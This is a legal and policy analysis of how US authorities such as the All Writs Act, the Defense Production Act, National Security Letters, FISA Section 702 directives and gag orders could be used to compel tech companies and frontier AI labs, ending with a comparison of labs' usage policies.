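In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that Farook's employer, San Bernardino County, had issued to him. The county consented to a search and the FBI had a warrant, but nobody knew the passcode. Apple had already given investigators the phone's online backups, but the latest was from about six weeks before the attack.

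The phone's contents were encrypted, and the FBI could unlock them only by guessing the passcode on the phone itself. Apple's operating system required someone to type each guess by hand, imposed delays of up to an hour after repeated mistakes, and might erase the phone's data after ten wrong guesses.

On February 16, 2016, federal magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help by writing a special version of its software that turned off the erase function, removed the added delays, and let the FBI send guesses from a computer. The phone's hardware would still need about 80 milliseconds to check each guess, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 14 minutes and all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

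The FBI could not simply write this software itself, because iPhones accept only software that carries Apple's digital signature. The order required the software to work only on Farook's phone. It also let Apple keep the phone and the software in its own building while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. Pym issued the order without hearing from Apple, but gave the company five business days to object. On February 25, Apple asked her to cancel it.

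### The test from *New York Telephone*

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to help them exercise their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Judges use it to fill gaps, for example when police can't carry out a valid warrant without someone else's help.

The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1977. FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had a court's permission to record the numbers dialed from two telephones. The telephone company refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to do this without alerting the suspects. The Court held that a judge could order the company to help. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how great a burden the order imposed, and whether the FBI needed the help.

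The telephone company was closely connected to the gambling because the suspects were using its lines for it. It was also a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. Apple argued that it had sold the phone and had no more to do with Farook's crime than a carmaker has to do with a driver's crime. The government replied that Apple still controlled the phone's software, since Apple had written it and the phone would accept only changes Apple had signed.

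The burden on the telephone company was small because it used the same recording devices in its own business and the FBI would pay it. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineering manager, estimated that Apple would need six to ten engineers and other employees for two to four weeks. The government replied that this could mean as few as six of Apple's roughly 100,000 employees for two weeks, and it had the better argument if labor is the only burden considered.

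Apple's stronger argument was that if it wrote the software once, other investigators would ask for it too. The Manhattan district attorney already had about 175 locked Apple devices. Apple would have to keep rebuilding the software or store it and protect it from thieves. The Supreme Court had not said whether a judge could count the work of complying with future orders, or the harm to customers' security, as part of the burden.

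The FBI told Pym that it could not open the phone without Apple. In a 1977 case, the Supreme Court had found no conceivable way for agents to carry out the surveillance without the telephone company's help. Apple said the government had not shown the same was true here, because it had not shown that it had asked other federal agencies for help. The FBI had also made its own task harder by having the county change the password to Farook's online account soon after the attack, which ended the chance that the phone would make a fresh backup.

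The two sides also disagreed about what Congress had decided. A 1994 law requires telephone carriers to build networks that police can tap, but it exempts "information services" and does not let officials dictate how companies design their equipment. Apple took this to mean that Congress had chosen not to grant the power the FBI wanted. The government thought Congress had not dealt with locked phones, which left a gap for the All Writs Act to fill.

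### Apple's argument that code is speech

Apple also relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Federal appeals courts had held that computer code can be speech, since programmers use it to express ideas to each other. Apple argued that an order to write and sign code would force it to express a view it rejected, that its customers' security should give way to the investigation.

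The government responded that it cared only about what the software did, that nobody outside Apple needed to read the code, and that Apple would remain free to criticize the order.

The earlier cases gave Apple limited help because they concerned people who wanted to publish code. In one, a 2001 case about a program for decrypting DVDs, the appeals court agreed that the program was speech but still upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban targeted what the program did. Apple would have needed a court to go further and hold that a company has a right not to write code that nobody else will read. Apple's argument about the limits of the All Writs Act seems stronger, since a judge could accept it without deciding any constitutional question.

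### The opposite ruling in Brooklyn

On February 29, 2016, less than two weeks after Pym's order, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused a similar request. The phone belonged to Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty in a methamphetamine case. It ran an older operating system, so Apple could extract data from it without writing new software. Apple had done this for investigators in at least 70 earlier cases and objected this time only after Orenstein asked for its views.

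Orenstein held that an order is not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" if it gives the government a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant. He also thought Apple would win on the factors from *New York Telephone*. For example, Apple had not helped Feng commit his crime and, unlike the telephone company, had no special duty to serve the public.

Orenstein's reasoning would apply with more force to San Bernardino, where Apple would have had to make something new. But a magistrate judge's opinion does not bind other judges. The government asked a district judge to reverse the ruling, then withdrew the request in April because someone had given it Feng's passcode.

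### How the FBI got in

Pym planned to hear arguments on March 22. The day before, the government asked her to postpone the hearing because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later the government said the method had worked, and Pym cancelled her order. James Comey, the FBI's director, implied that the bureau had paid more than $1.3 million for the method. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the seller was Azimuth Security, an Australian company.

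In March 2018 the Justice Department's Inspector General published a review of what the FBI had told Congress and the court. He found that the FBI's statements were not false, because it had no way into the phone when it made them. But the unit responsible for the phone had not asked everyone in the bureau who might help. The head of another unit, which used hacking tools in national security cases, began asking his outside contractors only around the time of the court application, and one of them had already done about 90 percent of the work on a way in.

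A senior FBI official told the Inspector General she worried that some colleagues preferred a court ruling to a technical solution. The head of the unit responsible for the phone complained to a colleague when a technical solution ended the lawsuit. The Inspector General blamed poor communication for the FBI's failure to search properly for one before it went to court. In similar cases, a company may want to demand evidence of what investigators have tried, rather than accept their word that nobody else can help.

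Apple never wrote the software, so in one sense its refusal succeeded. But the refusal delayed the FBI's access to Farook's data by only six weeks.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can give a company orders without a court case or a warrant. Title I, which contains the power to compel, covers work he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The law defines national defense to include homeland security, so an administration could try to use the Act for domestic surveillance as well as war.

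Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act, setting priorities and allocating resources. The government routinely uses the priorities power to put its orders ahead of a company's other work, including orders for software and IT services. It can also require a capable company to accept a contract. The allocation power lets it allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president chooses. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

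A president does not have to sign each order under the Defense Production Act, because a 2012 executive order divides that power among departments. The Commerce Department handles most industrial goods and services, and it lets the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security place priority orders for approved programs. These orders carry a rating, and a company must schedule them ahead of unrated ones. Either department could therefore demand priority access to an AI lab's existing model, even if other customers had to wait.

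A person who willfully disobeys an order under the Defense Production Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Representative Warren Davidson (2026) proposed raising the maximum fine to $100,000, which would still be trivial for a frontier lab. The greater threat is that the Act lets the government ask a court to order compliance. A lab that defied the court would be in contempt, as Lavabit was.

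The Act shields companies from liability for damages that result from obeying it, for instance if a government order makes them late in serving a private customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists this provision among the few that do not expire.

Commerce's regulations also let a company reject a rated order if it doesn't supply the requested item or perform the requested service, or if the buyer won't accept its regularly established terms of sale. But Rozenshtein points out that both defenses apply only if Commerce does not direct otherwise. Commerce answers to the president, so an administration that wanted to force an order through could remove these defenses, and the lab would then have to argue in court that the Act itself did not authorize the order.

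The Act originally let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. An administration could still try to order a copy of a model's weights by contract. That would be easier if the lab already sold installed copies, as Anthropic does, than if it offered the model only on its own servers.

### Whether the Act is in force

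As of November 30, 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on December 11. Congress had extended it for short periods in November and December 2025, the second time until September 30, 2026. The latest extension moved that date to December 11 and left the president's powers unchanged (Congressional Record, 2026). It was part of a temporary funding law that the president signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

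*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had still not agreed on a replacement for that funding law. Congress could extend the Act in the replacement or in a separate bill. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, but also two lapses in the last 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and another in October and November 2025. A lab might escape an order if the Act lapsed again, but it would be unwise to count on the lapse lasting.

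A proposed law, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president could use Title I's priorities power only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August. Even if it passed, it would probably do little to restrain a president determined to use the Act, because the president can declare a national emergency.

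The Defense Production Act already requires the president to make certain findings, including that the material in question is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as conditions for using Title I, but the statute requires them only for controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The president might not have to make them before demanding that one lab supply one agency.

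### The same model without usage restrictions

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the company's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The administration dropped the threat within days, apparently in favor of other punishments, according to Lawfare. No court has therefore decided whether the Act could be used this way. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reports that some experts said such a use would be unprecedented.

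The main question is whether Claude without those limits is the same product. Rozenshtein expects the government to argue that it is, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the contract terms would differ. Anthropic would argue that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. If the court agreed with Anthropic, the government would have to show that the Act lets it force a company to supply something the company doesn't normally make.

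The government could instead rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. Rozenshtein says this broad wording arguably favors the government, but he cites the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who thinks neither side is certain to win.

Anthropic's contracts offer evidence for both sides. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The government could cite this to show that Anthropic adjusts its terms for different buyers. But the court also found that the policy for Pentagon work had always banned the two uses in dispute, which makes those bans look much more like regular terms of sale.

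A lab might have a stronger legal case for refusing if it hosted the model. An order to turn off the real-time safeguards on the commercial version of Claude would require engineers to change a running service, and a court might find it harder to describe that as only a change in contract terms. With an installed copy like Claude Gov, nobody has to change any software to remove the contract's limits.

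### A retrained model

A lab can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the refusal then depends on the model's weights rather than on a contract. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) cites an Axios report that Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic "tailor its model to the military's needs". The district court's account mentions only supplying Anthropic's services without the restrictions, so it is unclear whether Hegseth wanted the model retrained.

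Retraining a model looks much more like making a new product. Baker argues that if Congress had wanted companies to make things they don't ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly in the Act. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of presidents who claim vast powers from vague laws. The Court used this approach, called the major questions doctrine, to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

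The government has replies to both points. The Act exists to let presidents direct industry, so a court could hardly find it surprising when a president does so. Its definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology item, which might cover retraining. DHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have also taken the view that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't normally supply.

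President Biden used a different part of the Act, Title VII, to require AI companies to report on their training and safety tests. This makes it harder to argue that AI falls outside the Act altogether. But the power to collect information from a company does not imply the power to make it redesign its product.

Rozenshtein considers the Apple cases the closest comparison for forced retraining. In those cases the government relied on the All Writs Act, which Congress wrote only to help courts do their work. The Defense Production Act would give the government a better legal basis, because Congress wrote it to compel companies. Still, he thinks judges might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

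### A worked case: removing a refusal to profile citizens

Suppose DHS wants an AI model to read the posts of a million Americans and rank them by hostility to the president. The lab that developed the model has trained it to refuse to profile citizens by their political views. DHS orders the lab to supply a version that won't refuse, and says it needs the model to find people who might attack federal buildings.

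If DHS relied on the All Writs Act, its claim would probably fail before a judge reached the *New York Telephone* factors, because the Act only helps courts exercise powers they already have, and there is no warrant or other court order for the lab to help carry out.

DHS would have a stronger case if it had lawfully seized a suspect's phone and wanted the model to profile everyone in his messages. A judge could then apply the factors, but most of the factors would still favor the lab. The lab didn't make or lock the phone, so its connection to the case is weaker than Apple's was. DHS also doesn't strictly need the model, since analysts could read the messages, though more slowly. The government's best argument would be that the burden is small, especially if a few engineers could remove the model's refusal in a week or two. The lab would answer that it also had to test the new version for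 other changes in behavior, and that every agency would soon want a copy.

The Defense Production Act gives DHS a much better chance. DHS needs no warrant to use it, and judges tend to defer to a president who says something is necessary for national defense. DHS could also argue that labs already adjust refusals for government customers. In 2025, according to the district court, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. The lab would have to distinguish between helping with public health work and building a tool it had never offered to anyone.

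I think that distinction would be the lab's strongest argument under the Act, because a court could accept it by reading the statute narrowly.

A lab could also object under the First Amendment. It has a better claim than Apple had that the order would make it express something it rejects, because a model's answers are words written for a reader, whereas nobody would have read Apple's code. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of platforms' algorithmic choices as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

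If the lab had banned profiling only in its usage policy, it would lose much of this protection. DHS could ask for the same weights on new terms, and the Act supports that demand better than any other except simple priority access. DHS also wouldn't have to reveal what it wanted the model for. If the refusal were trained into the model, DHS would have to identify it in order to have it removed, so the lab would at least learn what kind of misuse to suspect.

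A lab that received such an order would probably comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge to block the order temporarily. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes do this within days. The lab would need the ruling before it delivered the new model, because DHS would still know the names on its list even if the lab won later. The time needed for retraining and testing would give the judge a chance to act first. If DHS only wanted new terms for a copy it had already installed, it could start work the same day.

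## Secret orders: National Security Letters, FISA directives and gag orders

When a judge ordered Apple to help unlock the San Bernardino phone, its chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter to customers explaining why Apple objected. Many government orders forbid a company to discuss them publicly. The FBI can demand customer records in a National Security Letter (NSL), usually with a gag order. Intelligence agencies can send a company a secret directive under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and prosecutors can ask a judge to attach a gag order to an ordinary warrant or subpoena. A company can challenge all of these in court.

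### National Security Letters

The FBI issues National Security Letters for communications records under 18 U.S.C. 2709. A senior official, such as the head of a field office, certifies in writing that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. An investigation of an American can't be based solely on activities that the First Amendment protects. No judge checks any of this before the FBI sends the letter.

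A company that receives a National Security Letter (NSL) must provide the customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, which can show whom the customer contacted. The FBI can't use an NSL to demand the contents of messages. It can add a gag order by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or with diplomacy. The company may still tell a lawyer and the employees whose help it needs to comply.

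Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 3511, gives the company two ways to object. It can ask a federal district court to cancel the demand as unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful. Or it can tell the FBI that it wants a judge to review the gag. The government then has 30 days to ask a court to approve the gag, and the judge must approve it if there is good reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. If the company ignores the letter, the government has to ask a court to enforce it, as with other administrative subpoenas.

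The FBI issued 8,865 National Security Letters in 2025, containing 29,203 separate requests for information, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The FBI issued 10,854 letters in 2024. The number of people affected is smaller than the number of requests, because the FBI often asks several companies about the same person.

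### Nicholas Merrill's letter

Nicholas Merrill owned Calyx, a small internet provider in New York. In early 2004 an FBI agent delivered an NSL that demanded records about one of his customers and forbade him to tell anyone about it. The statute then did not describe any way to challenge a letter or say that a recipient could consult a lawyer. Merrill went to the American Civil Liberties Union, which sued on his behalf under the name John Doe.

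Judge Victor Marrero struck down the NSL statute in September 2004. Congress amended it in 2006, partly by adding a right to challenge the letters in court. Later that year the FBI withdrew its demand for Merrill's records but kept the gag in place. Marrero ruled against the amended law too, but in 2008 a federal appeals court upheld most of it. The court required the government to start a review of the gag when a company asked for one, and to give the judge a good reason for it. Congress later wrote a version of this procedure into the statute.

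A 2010 settlement let Merrill identify himself as John Doe but not disclose what the FBI had asked for. He sued again in 2014 and won in 2015. When the gag ended that November, almost 12 years after the letter arrived, he revealed that the FBI had sought the customer's web browsing history, online purchases and the internet addresses of everyone the customer had corresponded with. The FBI had also claimed that it could use an NSL to get cell phone location data, though it said it had stopped doing so.

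Merrill never handed over the records, so he won the dispute over the data quite early. But in a 2007 newspaper article, which he had to publish anonymously, he complained that the gag had kept him, one of the few people who had fought the FBI, from telling members of Congress about his experience while they debated whether to renew the law.

Later companies have had little success challenging the gags as a whole. The phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare argued that NSL gags violate the First Amendment. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the amended law, finding that its safeguards satisfied the strictest test courts use for limits on speech. A company can still show that a particular gag has lasted too long, as Merrill did.

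### Gag orders on warrants and subpoenas

Prosecutors use a different law, 18 U.S.C. 2705(b), to get gag orders, often called delayed-notice orders, that stop a provider from telling a customer about an ordinary warrant, subpoena or court order. A judge considers each gag order before it takes effect, and must grant it if there is reason to believe that telling the customer would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee, destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm an investigation. The judge decides how long the gag lasts. The provider can ask the court to change or cancel it, and can tell the customer about the demand once the gag ends.

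ODNI's report does not count these orders, but they seem to be common. A Microsoft executive told Congress in 2021 that federal investigators sent the company between 2,400 and 3,500 of them a year. Microsoft had sued over the practice in 2016, when more than two-thirds of the gag orders it had recently received had no end date. It dropped the case in 2017 after the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most gag orders to one year.

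One such order hid a demand for records of some of the president's opponents. In February 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, prosecutors investigating leaks sent Apple a grand jury subpoena for account information linked to 109 phone numbers and email addresses. Some belonged to Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee, including Adam Schiff, one of Trump's best-known critics. The subpoena came with a gag order, which the government renewed until 2021. Apple handed over account information but said it could not have known what the investigation was about without searching its users' accounts.

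The Justice Department's Inspector General later found that prosecutors had sought the records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff in their leak investigations. He found no evidence that the career prosecutors had political motives, so this may not have been a misuse. But Apple could not have known either way, because a company that receives a list of phone numbers and a gag order knows very little about why the government wants the data, and the order prevents it from asking the people on the list.

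Challenging a gag does not let a company withhold the data in the meantime. In January 2023, prosecutors investigating Trump, then out of office, obtained a warrant for data from his Twitter account and an order forbidding Twitter to tell him. Twitter wanted a judge to rule on the gag before it handed over the data. The judge instead set a fine that started at $50,000 and doubled every day. Twitter finished handing over the data three days late and owed $350,000. A federal appeals court upheld both the fine and the gag.

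### Section 702 directives

Section 702 of FISA (50 U.S.C. 1881a) lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that describes a category of intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism. They also write rules for choosing targets and handling data about Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court of 11 federal judges, decides whether the certification and the rules are lawful. An approved certification lasts up to a year.

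Analysts choose individual targets without a judge's approval, and each target must be a foreigner whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the United States. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20 percent more than the year before. The court does sometimes refuse a certification. In February 2025 it rejected one covering drug trafficking because the rules for handling Americans' information were too loose, then approved it in April after the government changed the rules.

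The government then sends a directive to a company. The company must provide the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed to collect the targets' communications, and keep the collection secret. The government pays for the work, and the company gets immunity from lawsuits over it. A company that objects can petition the secret court, which normally has 30 days to decide once a judge finds the petition isn't frivolous. Either side can appeal to a three-judge court of review, and then to the Supreme Court.

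An administration can't lawfully use Section 702 to target an American critic. But if the critic writes to a foreigner who is a target, the government collects those messages too, and the FBI can search for them by the critic's name without a warrant. The FBI used 7,413 search terms associated with Americans in 2025. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) notes that declassified court opinions document improper FBI searches connected to racial justice protests and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The company that supplied the messages has no part in these searches and would not normally learn of them.

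### Yahoo's challenge

The best-known challenge to such directives began before Section 702 existed. In late 2007 Yahoo received directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that worked in much the same way. Yahoo refused to comply, and in November the government asked the surveillance court to compel it.

Yahoo argued that the directives violated the Fourth Amendment because the government would collect Yahoo customers' messages without a warrant. The temporary law also allowed the government to target Americans abroad, which made the objection stronger than it would be under Section 702. Yahoo's lawyers had to argue without seeing some of the classified material the government gave the judge.

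Judge Reggie Walton ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. The company appealed but could not get the order suspended during the appeal. The government then asked Walton to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 for every day it refused to comply. Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who represented Yahoo, later said the fine would have doubled each week. Starting at $250,000 a day, the total would have reached about $26 million after four weeks and $1.79 billion after ten. It would have passed Yahoo's 2007 profit of about $660 million in the ninth week.

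Yahoo began complying in May. In August the court of review upheld the directives. It agreed that Yahoo could argue on behalf of its customers, who did not know about the surveillance and so could not object themselves. But it held that the government does not need a warrant to collect foreign intelligence about people it reasonably believes are abroad, and that the program's safeguards made the collection reasonable.

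The court published a censored version of its opinion in January 2009 without naming Yahoo. The company's role became known only in 2013, after Snowden's leaks, and in September 2014 the government released about 1,500 pages of the case file. Until then, Yahoo could not answer critics who assumed it had cooperated willingly.

Yahoo seems to have acted differently a few years later. Reuters reported in 2016 that, to comply with a classified government demand, the company had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for certain characters. According to Reuters, Yahoo's leaders decided not to fight the demand and didn't tell the company's security team, which found the program and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report is right, even the employees responsible for protecting users couldn't object until the program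 was already running, because it had been kept secret from them.

### The lapse of Section 702

In 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 until April 20, 2026. As that date approached, Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes, while members of both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. The House rejected the 18-month extension and blocked a five-year bill with limited reforms. Congress then extended the law for ten days, and later until June 12.

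Longer bills to renew Section 702 kept failing. The House voted 235 to 191 on April 29 for a renewal until 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 on June 5 against considering it, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Trump had also chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, as acting Director of National Intelligence, and Democrats refused to support even a short extension while he held the job. The short extension failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, and the law lapsed on June 12.

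The surveillance continued because the law allows collection until the court's existing certifications expire. They expire on March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not restored the law, though the administration wanted it back and some of the law's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that this was still unsettled on November 18.

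In April, some phone carriers indicated that they might stop taking part if the law expired, because they feared lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). In November, Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in collection. He still worried that internet companies might refuse to cooperate later.

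A company that did refuse would probably lose. In KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a critic of the program, says that companies must still comply and that the surveillance court would quickly make them. A company that held out would risk a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo's case also helps the government, because Walton ordered Yahoo to obey directives issued under the Protect America Act two months after the act expired in February 2008. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, was less certain that the existing certifications would be enough and warned of "high-stakes litigation".

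The public also lacks information it needs to judge the program. When the surveillance court approved the current certifications in March 2026, it reportedly found that FBI search filters let analysts look at Americans' communications without the required approvals and records. The law gave the administration until September 13 to publish the opinion or a summary, but it had released neither by October 27, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Both a company deciding whether to challenge a directive and a member of Congress deciding whether to renew the law would want to read that opinion.

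### Whether a frontier lab counts as a provider

Section 702 applies to an "electronic communication service provider", a term that includes phone companies, email services and businesses that store or process data for customers. In 2022 an unnamed company persuaded the surveillance court that it did not meet the definition, and the court of review agreed the next year. The New York Times reported that the dispute concerned a data center. The government asked Congress to change the law.

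When Congress renewed Section 702 of FISA in April 2024, it expanded the definition of companies that the government can compel to help with surveillance. The definition now includes any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" electronic communications. It excludes some businesses and buildings, such as hotels, homes and restaurants, but is still broad. Senator Ron Wyden warned that it could cover almost anyone who works near a server or a router. The Justice Department promised to use it only for the kind of company involved in the court case that prompted the change, but the statute does not contain that limit.

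A frontier lab that hosts its own chatbot very likely falls under this definition. If users' conversations count as electronic communications, as Pfefferkorn argues, the lab has access to equipment that stores such communications. Some labs may also have fallen under the older definition, because they process data for customers. No directive to a frontier lab seems to have become public, but given the secrecy rules, this is only weak evidence that no lab has received one.

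If a lab rents its servers, the government might instead serve the directive on the company that owns them, since that company also has access to the equipment, and the lab might never find out. Encryption could keep the company from reading the data if only the lab held the keys, but a model normally has to process a user's prompt in readable form, so the prompt would be exposed at least briefly on the rented machine.

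NSLs may also not apply to AI labs. The statute covers providers of "electronic communication service", and a lab could argue that a chatbot isn't such a service because the user is not communicating with another person. If the lab lost, the FBI could use an NSL to find out who held an account, but not what the user had typed.

### Data, help with collecting it, and changes to a model

All three tools concern information. An NSL obtains records, and a delayed-notice order only keeps another demand secret. A Section 702 directive can also require assistance, which might include engineering work. If Reuters was right about Yahoo, a secret order has already led a company to write new surveillance software, which is close to what Apple refused to do for the FBI.

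Suppose the government is targeting a foreign official who uses an American lab's chatbot. A FISA directive could probably make the lab send an agency copies of his conversations as he types them, and perhaps write software to do it. The government would find it much harder to use the directive to make the lab train its model to help an agency profile people, because the statute requires only the assistance needed to collect communications, and a retrained model would analyze them afterwards.

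A less clear case is an order to make the chatbot ask the official where he plans to travel next month. The government might argue that this counts as assistance in acquiring intelligence. The lab could make a good argument that the law lets the government collect conversations people choose to have, but not use the company to start new ones. No published ruling has decided the question or used any of these tools to change how a model behaves. But the surveillance court's important rulings can stay secret for months or years, so the lack of a published ruling is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for the Defense Production Act.

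### What a silenced company can still do

A company under a gag order can still go to court, and sometimes that is enough. Merrill kept his customer's records from the FBI, and the unnamed company won in two secret courts before Congress changed the law. But a gagged company loses most of the other means of making refusal effective. Apple's customers could support it in 2016 because they knew what the FBI wanted. Yahoo had to fight in secret, so its customers couldn't threaten to leave, its employees couldn't protest, and voters couldn't complain to Congress. Yahoo also paid to fight the order without getting any credit for it, which probably makes executives less willing to fight the next one.

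Companies try to offset some of this secrecy by publishing transparency reports, which count the government demands they receive. Since 2015, federal law has let them report national security demands only in ranges. A company that counts NSLs separately from FISA orders can use ranges of 500, starting with 0 to 499. If it combines the two, it can use narrower ranges, down to 100 for a full year. FISA orders for a new kind of product must stay out of the report for 540 days, so the first order for a lab's new service could remain hidden for about 18 months.

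Twitter wanted to publish the exact numbers of national security requests it had received, including zeros, and sued in 2014 after the government refused. A district judge ruled against it in 2020. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2023, finding that exact figures could help foreign adversaries learn which services the government was watching, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The blogging company Automattic argues on its *National security* page that the reporting limits reduce users' trust, but it follows them.

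The ranges can show whether a company receives a handful of demands or thousands, but not whether one of them concerned a president's critic. Even an exact count would not have helped Schiff, because the government sought his information in a single subpoena covering 109 phone numbers and email addresses. ODNI's totals are more precise, but they don't name the companies.

Some companies use a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have never received a certain kind of secret order. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that it may have received one. Reddit's transparency report for 2014 included a canary, but the next year's did not. When users asked why, Reddit's chief executive said he had been advised not to say anything either way.

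It is unclear whether a company can legally remove a canary once an order has arrived. The company would argue that the government can't force it to publish a false statement. The government could reply that removing the statement discloses the order, which the gag forbids. No court appears to have settled the matter, and the government's success against Twitter suggests a company could lose.

A canary would also be of little use to a large lab. A lab with hundreds of millions of users would probably receive a routine NSL sooner or later, and would have to remove the canary even if the demand was proper. After that, it could not use the canary to signal a later and more worrying order.

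A lab can do more by announcing in advance how it will respond to secret orders. Automattic's public policy is to request court review of the gag on every NSL it receives, and to share the letter with the affected user if the gag ends. A lab could promise the same, and also commit to challenging any directive to change a model. These promises would not reveal any particular order, but employees and customers would know what the lab had promised, and the government would know that it would have to justify each gag to a judge.

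## Usage policies: what they forbid and what enforces them

Through its usage policy, a lab announces in advance what it will refuse to support. But the main American labs forbid different things, and they can loosen their rules for government customers. A lab also loses most of its means of enforcing the rules when its model runs inside a classified network.

### What the public policies forbid

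The table below compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and xAI's acceptable use policy (2026), which xAI now publishes under the name SpaceXSI. OpenAI's current version took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's took effect on November 12, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

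| Lab | Surveillance | Weapons | Political repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans tracking people without their consent | Bans designing weapons and writing targeting software | Bans censorship for governments and deceptive or intimidating voter suppression |
| OpenAI | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorization | Bans developing, buying or using weapons | Bans election interference and interfering with people's human rights |
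| Google | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | No specific rule, but bans content that facilitates violence | Bans deceptive claims about government or democratic processes |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | General bans on stalking, espionage and violating privacy | Bans developing chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction | No specific rule |

If an agency used a lab's ordinary commercial service to make the list of protest organizers described earlier, Anthropic would have the clearest grounds to object. Its policy forbids tracking people's movements or associations even "through analysis of previously collected data", which covers phone records bought from a broker. It also forbids using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate. OpenAI could cite its ban on profiling, and Google its ban on tracking. xAI has no rule specifically on government surveillance,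 so it would have to argue that the list was illegal or violated someone's privacy.

Taken literally, Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons rules would keep their models out of much military work, but both companies have supplied the Pentagon by making exceptions.

### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic says it may tailor its restrictions by contract to a government agency's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. Before agreeing, the company considers how much independent and democratic oversight an agency faces, among other things. It keeps its bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, designing or using weapons, and malicious cyber operations.

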